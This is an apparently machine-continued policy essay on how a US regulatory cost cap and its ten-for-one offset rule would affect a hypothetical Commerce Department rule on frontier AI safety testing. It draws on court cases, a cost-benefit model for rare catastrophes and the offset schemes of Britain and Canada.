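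The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) avoided the need for offsets by reclassifying a rule as deregulatory. The rule requires aircraft to have altimeters that can withstand interference from new wireless services. Operators will pay $336 million to $496 million a year, or about $4.4 billion over 20 years, according to American Action Forum's *A Curious “Deregulatory” Cost-adding Rule* (2026). The FAA had called the proposed version a regulatory action, but called the final version deregulatory on the grounds that it "enables safe wireless access" to a band of radio frequencies.

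This may be justified. Congress ordered the government to auction radio frequencies in the band, and Clark's guidance lets an agency count the surplus from activities that a rule makes possible. If the new wireless services were worth more than the altimeters cost, the rule's total cost could be negative. But the FAA published no such calculation. It also expects the auction winners to reimburse much of the operators' spending, which shifts the cost of the equipment without reducing it.

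Commerce could make the same argument for the example rule, saying that safety testing lets hospitals, banks and government agencies use AI models they would otherwise avoid, and that this extra use is worth more than $100 million a year. If OIRA agreed, the rule would count as deregulatory and need no offsets. The argument would be weaker than the FAA's, because nothing now prevents hospitals or banks from using these models, while interference with altimeters can endanger aircraft.

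HHS claimed an exemption for its 2026 rule on health insurance markets, which adds almost 18.6 million hours of paperwork a year and costs about $2.4 billion over five years. The exemption is for rules that save the federal government a lot of money, and it appears only in the first footnote of OIRA's paper on accounting methods. At the time, American Action Forum's *Major Swings in Cost Savings and Added Paperwork* (2026) found only one other rule for which the exemption had been explicitly claimed, a proposal also from HHS.

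The example rule would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption because it would increase Commerce's staff spending. The health rule is more useful as evidence of how the White House applies the budget. It costs $588 million a year, almost six times as much as the example rule, yet it needed no offsets because it served another of the president's goals, lower federal spending.

### What happens to an agency that misses its target

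An agency that ends the fiscal year without enough offsets must send OMB the catch-up plan described in Question 43 of the guidance, but it faces no fine and its rule stays in force. If Commerce lacked enough offsets for the example rule in September 2028, its plan would be due on 30 October, less than three months before Trump left office.

In Trump's first term, OMB projected savings of about $18 billion for fiscal year 2019, but agencies achieved $13.5 billion. No agency appears to have been publicly penalized for the shortfall. OMB may have pressured officials privately, but private pressure alone would not make the budget very strict.

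OMB has far more power before a rule is published. OIRA can refuse to clear a significant rule until the agency has the required ten repeals and savings, and without clearance the agency ordinarily can't publish it. The compliance plan therefore mainly affects agencies that OMB has already allowed to proceed without enough offsets, for example because Congress set a deadline.

### A willing and an unwilling White House

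If the White House wanted the example rule, it could get it past the budget by counting a large repeal against the cost, accepting a theory under which the rule saves money, or finding an exemption. It has already used each of these methods for other rules. The $1.09 billion shortfall would therefore not stop the rule, though Commerce would still have to write one that could survive in court.

If the White House opposed the rule, it could block it without the budget by keeping it off the regulatory agenda, or OIRA could return the draft for conflicting with the president's priorities. The budget would mainly give officials a neutral-sounding reason, because they could say that Commerce lacked offsets and avoid a public argument about whether frontier AI is dangerous.

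The budget would matter more if the White House had no firm view. Commerce would then depend on career staff at OIRA, who would start from the default assumptions, and on a director with little reason to use another department's credits to offset the rule. A rule might wait for years without anyone having decided against it. The fuel, aviation and health rules can't show how often this happens, because they all got through. An agency that drops an idea early because it has no offsets leaves no entry in the Federal Register.

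Fewer formal rules don't always mean less control over companies. CEI's *Trump 2.0* argues that regulators now set AI policy less through formal rules than through pressure on companies, government purchasing, technical standards and partnerships, and it makes the same point about the government's stakes in companies such as Intel. CEI wants less intervention of every kind, so it has no incentive to make the budget look easy to evade. A White House that opposed a written AI rule could therefore block it for lack of offsets while continuing to tell individual developers what to do.

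### Public Citizen v. Trump

If the budget held up an AI safety rule, the people the rule would have protected would have trouble challenging the budget in court. The main precedent is *Public Citizen v. Trump*, which Public Citizen, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Communications Workers of America filed against the 2017 order in Washington, D.C. in February 2017. They argued that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to weigh the cost of unrelated rules, which Congress had not mentioned in the agencies' statutes.

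Judge Randolph Moss never decided whether the groups were right. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged conduct caused and a ruling could remedy. The groups had argued, among other things, that the order discouraged them from asking for new protections because each one could mean losing two old ones. Moss did not accept that this was enough for standing, and he dismissed the first complaint in February 2018.

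The groups tried again with more detail about particular rules. One proposed rule would have made new cars broadcast their position and speed to each other to prevent crashes. The Transportation Department had published the proposal in January 2017 and then let it stall, and some of the groups' members said they wanted to buy cars with the technology. In February 2019 Moss found these allegations plausible enough for the case to continue. In December 2019, after looking at the evidence, he ruled for the government because the groups had not proved that the order had held up the rules they wanted. For the car rule, the department also had to consider competing technologies and a dispute over radio frequencies.

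California, Minnesota and Oregon brought a separate suit in 2019. Moss dismissed it in April 2020, again for lack of standing. No suit against the 2025 order appears to have produced a ruling.

The example rule would raise the same difficulty about causation. If Commerce proposed the rule and then stopped work on it, Hugging Face could point to a real injury from the July 2026 hack. But to sue over the budget, it would also have to show that another attack was likely, that the rule would probably have reduced the danger, and that Commerce would have issued the rule if it had found the offsets. The department could truthfully answer that it doubted its legal authority. Someone who feared a future catastrophe would have an even weaker case, because courts require an injury that is imminent and particular to the plaintiff.

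If Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that the rule was ready and lacked only ten repeals, a plaintiff could prove causation far more easily than Public Citizen could. However, agencies have strong reasons to avoid such an admission.

Section 8 of the deregulation order denies outsiders any right to enforce it, so they cannot sue an agency for disobeying it. An AI developer therefore could not get the example rule struck down on the ground that Commerce had completed only nine repeals, and a safety group could not force OMB to grant an exemption that seemed to apply. Section 8 does not prevent a suit claiming that the order itself is unconstitutional or violates a statute, as Public Citizen argued about the 2017 order.

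### Challenging the repeals

Opponents of the budget have a better chance against the repeals it encourages. A person who loses a legal protection when an agency repeals a rule usually has a concrete injury and can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency then has to defend its reasons, and under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a court can reject the repeal if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Wanting to offset the cost of an AI rule would be such a factor under almost any environmental or consumer statute.

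In Question 41 of the guidance, Clark bars agencies from citing the need for offsets as a reason for a repeal. The ban seems designed to avoid this problem. An agency that obeys it will defend each repeal under the governing statute without mentioning the budget.

Courts usually accept an agency's stated reason, but not always. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the explanation was contrived. If internal messages showed that Commerce had repealed a fisheries rule only because it needed a tenth action, a court might apply the same reasoning, though plaintiffs rarely see such messages.

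A repeal can also fail in court for more ordinary reasons, such as a missing analysis or a misreading of the law. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked legal challenges to deregulation and related policies in Trump's first term, and his agencies lost more than three-quarters of them. If a court struck down a repeal that Commerce had used to offset the example AI rule, the rule would stay in force because its validity does not depend on the budget. Commerce might have to find another offset, but only if OMB asked for one.

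### How the 2017 order ended

Biden revoked the 2017 order in Executive Order 13992 on 20 January 2021, the day he took office. This required no vote in Congress and no public comment period. He argued that agencies needed flexibility to regulate in response to the pandemic, the economic crisis and climate change. In the same order, he revoked several related orders and told agencies to rescind the policies that implemented them and disband the task forces that had looked for rules to repeal.

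The revocation cancelled the requirement to find offsets but did not restore the repealed rules. An agency that wanted one back had to go through rulemaking again, which could take years. Likewise, if Trump's successor revoked the 2025 order, Commerce would no longer have to find any remaining offsets for the example rule, but the regulations it had already repealed to offset the rule's cost would stay repealed.

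CEI sees this dependence on the president as the main weakness of such reforms and wants Congress to make them permanent by statute. A statutory budget could be much stricter than the present one if Congress let companies sue when an agency missed its offsets. A developer could then challenge an AI safety rule in court because the agency had repealed only nine rules instead of ten.

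## Should a rule against rare catastrophes be judged by a cap on costs?

A cap on costs is a poor test for a rule against rare catastrophes, because an agency has to find the same savings whether the rule removes a great danger or none. Advocates of caps reasonably reply that nobody can measure the benefit of preventing an event that has never happened, so officials could claim enough benefits to justify almost any expense. Britain and Canada have capped regulatory costs for years, but both left large costs outside their caps and made exceptions for safety or emergencies.

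### What a cap adds to the ordinary test

In its simplest form, cost-benefit analysis approves a rule when its benefits, B, exceed its costs, C. A binding cap demands more, because the agency also uses up savings that it could have put toward another rule. Economists describe such a limit with a shadow price, written here as λ (lambda). It is the net benefit that the public gives up for each dollar of savings the agency uses. A rule is then worth issuing only if

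B > (1 + λ) × C

If an agency has more savings than it can use, λ is zero and the two tests agree. Homeland Security is close to that position, but Commerce ended fiscal year 2025 with no savings. Suppose Commerce could get savings only by repealing rules that produce $1.50 of benefits for every dollar they cost. Each dollar saved would lose the public $1.50 of benefits, a net loss of $0.50, so λ would be 0.5. A new rule that returned $1.30 per dollar would pass the ordinary test but would not be worth the repeals. If Commerce could find no savings, the cap would in effect ban the new rule.

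OIRA does not calculate λ and asks only whether the agency has the savings. The full effect of a new rule and its offsets is

(benefits of the new rule − its costs) + (costs of the repealed rules − their benefits)

The regulatory budget counts only the new rule's costs and the savings from repealing old rules. It omits the harm that the new rule prevents and the harm that the old rules were preventing. When the savings equal the new costs, the net effect on the public is the harm the new rule prevents minus the harm the old rules were preventing.

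### Breaking even on a one-in-10,000 chance

Suppose the example rule guards against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion (an invented figure). At $100 million a year, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that disaster by 1 in 10,000, for example from ten in 10,000 to nine. For a disaster costing $1 billion, the damage threshold in the House draft of June 2026, it would have to lower the yearly probability by ten percentage points. With λ at 0.5, the reduction needed for the $1 trillion disaster rises to 1.5 in 10,000.

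The table shows the rule's expected annual effect in three cases. In the last two columns, Commerce offsets the rule by repealing other rules that also cost $100 million a year. The useless rules have no benefits, and the useful ones produce $150 million in benefits a year.

| True reduction in yearly probability | Example rule alone | With useless rules repealed | With useful rules repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
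| 1 in 100 | +$9.9 billion | +$10 billion | +$9.85 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0 | +$100 million | −$50 million |
| None | −$100 million | $0 | −$150 million |

Commerce would owe the same $1.09 billion in every row. If the rule lowers the probability by 1 in 100, it hardly matters which rules Commerce repeals, as long as a shortage of repeals doesn't block the new rule. Blocking it would cost the public an expected $9.9 billion a year. If the rule achieves nothing, blocking it would save $100 million a year. Someone unsure which of these two cases is true should want the rule if they give the first more than a 1 percent chance.

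A worthless AI rule leaves the public $100 million a year worse off than if Commerce had made the same repeals without it. The column for repeals of useless rules can obscure this loss, because the AI rule seems harmless there. The offset requirement produces the savings from those repeals only if Commerce would otherwise have kept the old rules.

Commerce could not tell from experience which row is right. If the chance of disaster is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a decade without one is about 99 percent likely, with or without the rule. Commerce would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as safety tests and smaller incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It would also have to count all the costs. If a 30-day wait cost the public nearly $1 billion a year, as under the higher surplus assumption used earlier, the break-even reduction would rise to about 11 in 10,000.

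### Compliance costs as hidden public spending

The classic defence of a cap is DeMuth (1980), *Constraining Regulatory Costs, Part Two*, written shortly before he became head of OIRA under President Ronald Reagan. It argues that the government has to raise taxes and win an appropriation from Congress to spend money itself, but faces no comparable limit when it orders companies to spend money, so officials have a reason to regulate even where direct spending would work better. The economist Robert Crandall had proposed a "shadow budget" in 1978 as a remedy, to cover the private resources that each agency commands. According to Broughel (2023), the United States first had a federal budget of this kind under Trump's 2017 order.

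The argument applies well to AI. The June House draft would authorize $100 million a year for Commerce's AI centre, but Congress would still have to vote to appropriate the money. The example rule would make developers spend the same amount without a vote on appropriations. Advocates also see leaving out benefits as deliberate. The Heritage Foundation's *Regulatory Budgeting* points out that a fiscal budget also records a programme's total cost and leaves voters and policymakers to decide whether it is worth the money.

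But this argument supports a different budget from Trump's. In DeMuth's design, Congress and the president would weigh benefits when setting each agency's limit, which would cover old rules as well as new ones. An agency could ask for more if it met an unforeseen danger. In his example, the Food and Drug Administration discovers that a food additive causes cancer, but a ban would cost more than the agency has left in its budget. Under the deregulation order, OMB sets the allowance without a vote in Congress, and nobody has to compare the value of AI safety with the value of other programmes. The order also requires agencies to identify ten old rules for repeal when they issue a new one, a condition Congress doesn't face when it funds a new programme.

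Compliance spending can also replace costs that other people already bear. The Economic Policy Institute's *EO Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* gives the example of workplace safety rules, without which injured workers pay through medical bills and lost wages. Similarly, AI developers' spending on security can spare other companies the cost of being hacked. The White House economists accept that harm to third parties can justify intervention, though they warn that regulators fail too. They estimate how much growth would follow from repealing Biden's rules by assuming that those rules have no market benefits, an assumption they admit is "surely violated in practice".

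### Ranking new rules and revisiting old ones

DeMuth also expected a cap to improve agencies' choices. Regulators fear a conspicuous disaster, he argued, so they may demand a 95 percent reduction in some risk when a 90 percent reduction would cost half as much. White House reviewers can't catch every case because they know less than the agency does. Under a cap, the agency has its own reason to choose the 90 percent reduction and save the difference for something better. DeMuth (2023), crediting Jim Tozzi, later restated the idea as a choice between two ways to delegate. A superior can review each decision, or set a limit and let the subordinate choose within it.

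This could improve the example rule. If a few tests revealed most of the dangerous capabilities, Commerce would have a reason to drop the others. But ranking rules requires estimates of their benefits, and Commerce would have little basis for comparing a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the chance of an AI disaster with the measured gains from a fisheries rule. Officials who had to justify their choice might favour the benefit they could document, or they might assume a disaster large enough to rank the AI rule above all others.

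The American Action Forum replies to critics that policymakers would rank rules by effectiveness, so a budget would not force them to repeal the best ones. The Regulatory Review's *Escalating Flawed Deregulatory Math* (2025), an essay co-written by the law professor Michael Livermore, disputes this for the ten-for-one requirement. It argues that the order doesn't require agencies to start with the most burdensome rules or with those whose costs exceed their benefits, and that ten repeals of middling value can take a lot of work. The essay also notes that the constraint falls mainly on Trump's own appointees, whom he would presumably trust to choose. The Forum is right that a sensible agency could rank its rules this way, but ten trivial repeals would earn it just as much credit under the order.

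A cap does give agencies a reason to review old rules. Dudley (2016), in *Can Fiscal Budget Concepts Improve Regulation*, observes that regulations have accumulated despite efforts to ensure that each new one has net benefits. Uncertainty about AI does not weaken this argument, since a useless fisheries rule should be repealed whatever an AI rule achieves. For the same reason, the argument supports a general duty to review old rules but doesn't explain why an AI rule should wait for that review.

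### The problem of speculative benefits

Advocates of caps distrust agencies' estimates. Crews (2026) writes in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* that the government's figures tend to understate costs and exaggerate benefits, and the Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* calls agencies' benefit estimates "often fragmentary and unreliable". Rare catastrophes make this problem much worse. If Commerce raised the assumed loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, reducing the probability of catastrophe by one in a million would justify the example rule, and nobody could prove either number wrong. DeMuth's answer is to do what households do when they can't put a value on a purchase, which is to ask what they can afford given their other spending.

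That is a good reason to limit the total an agency can spend on unproven dangers. A cap does this crudely, because a cheap rule that achieves nothing fits under it more easily than an expensive one that works. Requiring offsets can even make a mistake worse. If Commerce repealed useful rules to make room for a worthless AI rule, the public would lose $150 million a year instead of $100 million, because it would give up real protection and get none in return.

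Replacing a benefit test with a cost test does not remove the guesswork, because costs can be speculative too. DeMuth conceded that nobody can reliably measure what people lose when regulation slows innovation or delays a product. He cited studies whose estimates of one railroad policy's cost ranged from $53 million to $2.9 billion, and saw no point in a budget with entries that uncertain. Estimates of the charge for the example rule also varied by a factor of 17.

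Defenders of the cap can also say that the benefit test remains. In Question 35 of the OMB guidance, Clark says the deregulation order has "no effect on the consideration of benefits". A worthless AI rule should therefore fail with or without a cap. But if the benefit test works, the only additional rules the cap can stop are ones that pass that test.

The same answer requires agencies to weigh the benefits a repeal would lose. If OIRA enforced this strictly, Commerce could not give up useful rules to offset the AI rule, but it would run out of rules to repeal sooner. Lax enforcement would make offsets easier to find, but the public would lose more protection.

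Recent practice suggests that a cap on costs would lead to lax regulation. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that the order effectively replaces the test of benefits against costs with a comparison of costs and savings. This overstates the change in the formal rules, but they point out that in January 2026 EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of limiting pollution from gas turbines, citing uncertainty, although it had estimated such benefits for 30 years. There is far less evidence on AI catastrophes than on air pollution. If OIRA applied the same standard to the example rule, the analysis would state the rule's costs in dollars but only describe its main benefit.

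### What happened in Britain and Canada

According to Renda (2022), a dozen EU members, along with Canada, Korea and Mexico, have introduced some form of offset rule. He reports that in the Netherlands and Germany the focus on costs took priority over fuller analysis of what rules achieve. *Understanding Regulatory Innovation* (2017), a review of such systems worldwide, found that no country had shown that its system improved economic efficiency, but it adds that most of them aim only to cut costs such as paperwork.

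Britain adopted a one-for-one rule in 2011 and raised the ratio to two-for-one in 2013 and three-for-one in 2016. The ratios applied to the value of the savings, not the number of rules, so by 2016 a measure that cost businesses £100 million needed £300 million in savings. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, found that the responsible departments had never formally evaluated these schemes. The government estimated that it saved businesses £10 billion between 2010 and 2015, more than 90 percent of it from ten changes.

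The next target was to save another £10 billion by 2020. The National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* (2016) found that the government had counted £0.9 billion of savings toward it but excluded decisions that added £8.3 billion in costs, about half of them from a higher minimum wage. Nearly all the counted savings came from a new 5p charge on plastic bags, according to Public Finance's *Ministers accused of ‘creative accounting’ in efforts to cut business regulation*. Ministers treated the charge as a saving because it brought shops extra revenue.

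The auditors found that departmental budgets had made officials pay more attention to costs, as DeMuth would have predicted. But half of the 14 departments reported conflicts between deregulation and their other aims. Departments had rigorously considered the wider effects on society in only a third of a sample of impact assessments from 2014. A later target was to keep total costs level, but new rules added £17 billion a year to businesses' costs between December 2019 and August 2023, and the government abandoned the target in 2023.

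Britain now has a narrower target, a 25 percent cut in administrative costs, that excludes building safety rules. The National Audit Office links the exclusion to the government's response to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. The inquiry concluded in 2024 that the drive to deregulate had so dominated the responsible department that officials ignored or delayed matters of life and death. This is the clearest warning from abroad for a rule meant to prevent rare disasters, because Britain exempted building safety only after the fire.

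Canada's one-for-one rule, in place since 2012 and made law by the Government of Canada's *Red Tape Reduction Act* (2015), covers only paperwork. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Annual Report for the 2024 to 2025 Fiscal Year*, new rules added only 1.8 million Canadian dollars a year in paperwork that departments had to offset. In the same year, the 21 major regulations with full estimates had total costs of $50.4 billion and benefits of $76.2 billion, and those costs were subject only to cost-benefit analysis. Ten regulations went ahead although their measured costs exceeded their measured benefits, typically because some benefits had no dollar value. Under this system, Commerce would have to offset the paperwork for incident reports, but not the cost of testing models or protecting them from theft.

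Canadian ministers can also exempt a rule in an emergency or when an offset would endanger public health or safety. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Annual Report for the 2021 to 2022 Fiscal Year*, five of the six exemptions were of this type, mostly for COVID-19. There were none in 2024–25.

### Four possible repairs

OMB could let agencies issue urgent rules first and find the offsets later. It already allows this in emergencies, and Canada gives every department two years. A rule would then not have to wait for repeals while the danger grew, but Commerce would eventually have to find the same $1.09 billion in offsets whatever the rule prevented. The delay would also encourage agencies to put off the offsets indefinitely. In March 2022, Canada's fisheries department still had not fully offset a regulation from June 2015.

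A second fix would pool savings across the government, so Commerce could use credits from any department without asking OMB to approve each transfer. This would lower λ for an agency with few old rules to repeal, and the government could start with the cheapest repeals in any department. But one inflated estimate could offset the cost of almost any rule. EPA's disputed $769 billion in savings from repealing its greenhouse gas finding would cover the example rule about 700 times. Agencies would have a strong incentive to produce such estimates, and the cap would no longer limit costs much.

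OMB could also budget net benefits instead of costs, which would count both the benefits of new rules and the benefits lost by repealing old ones. If Commerce persuaded OIRA that the example rule lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the rule would earn a credit of $9.9 billion a year. Commerce could use that credit to offset 99 other rules that each cost $100 million a year and had no benefits. A more cautious version would subtract the lost benefits of repealed rules from the savings, without giving credit for the benefits of new rules. Agencies could still understate those losses, or decline to estimate them, as EPA did for gas turbines.

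An exemption for rules against catastrophic harm fits the problem best. Commerce would still have to show that the benefits justified the costs, but it would not have to wait for unrelated repeals. Agencies would be tempted to abuse the exemption by claiming that ordinary rules prevent catastrophes. A damage threshold alone would not stop this, because almost any hazard could cause more than $1 billion in damage in some scenario. OMB could require the agency to publish how much its rule must reduce the probability of the catastrophe to break even, along with its evidence that the rule achieves that reduction.

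Someone outside the agency would need to check that evidence. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress authorize its budget office or its auditors to estimate the effects of major rules, which could include this check. Canada has used its emergency exemption sparingly, which is mildly reassuring, but Canadian departments gain little from an exemption because their cap covers only paperwork. An American agency that could avoid ten repeals and a billion dollars in offsets would have much more reason to exaggerate.
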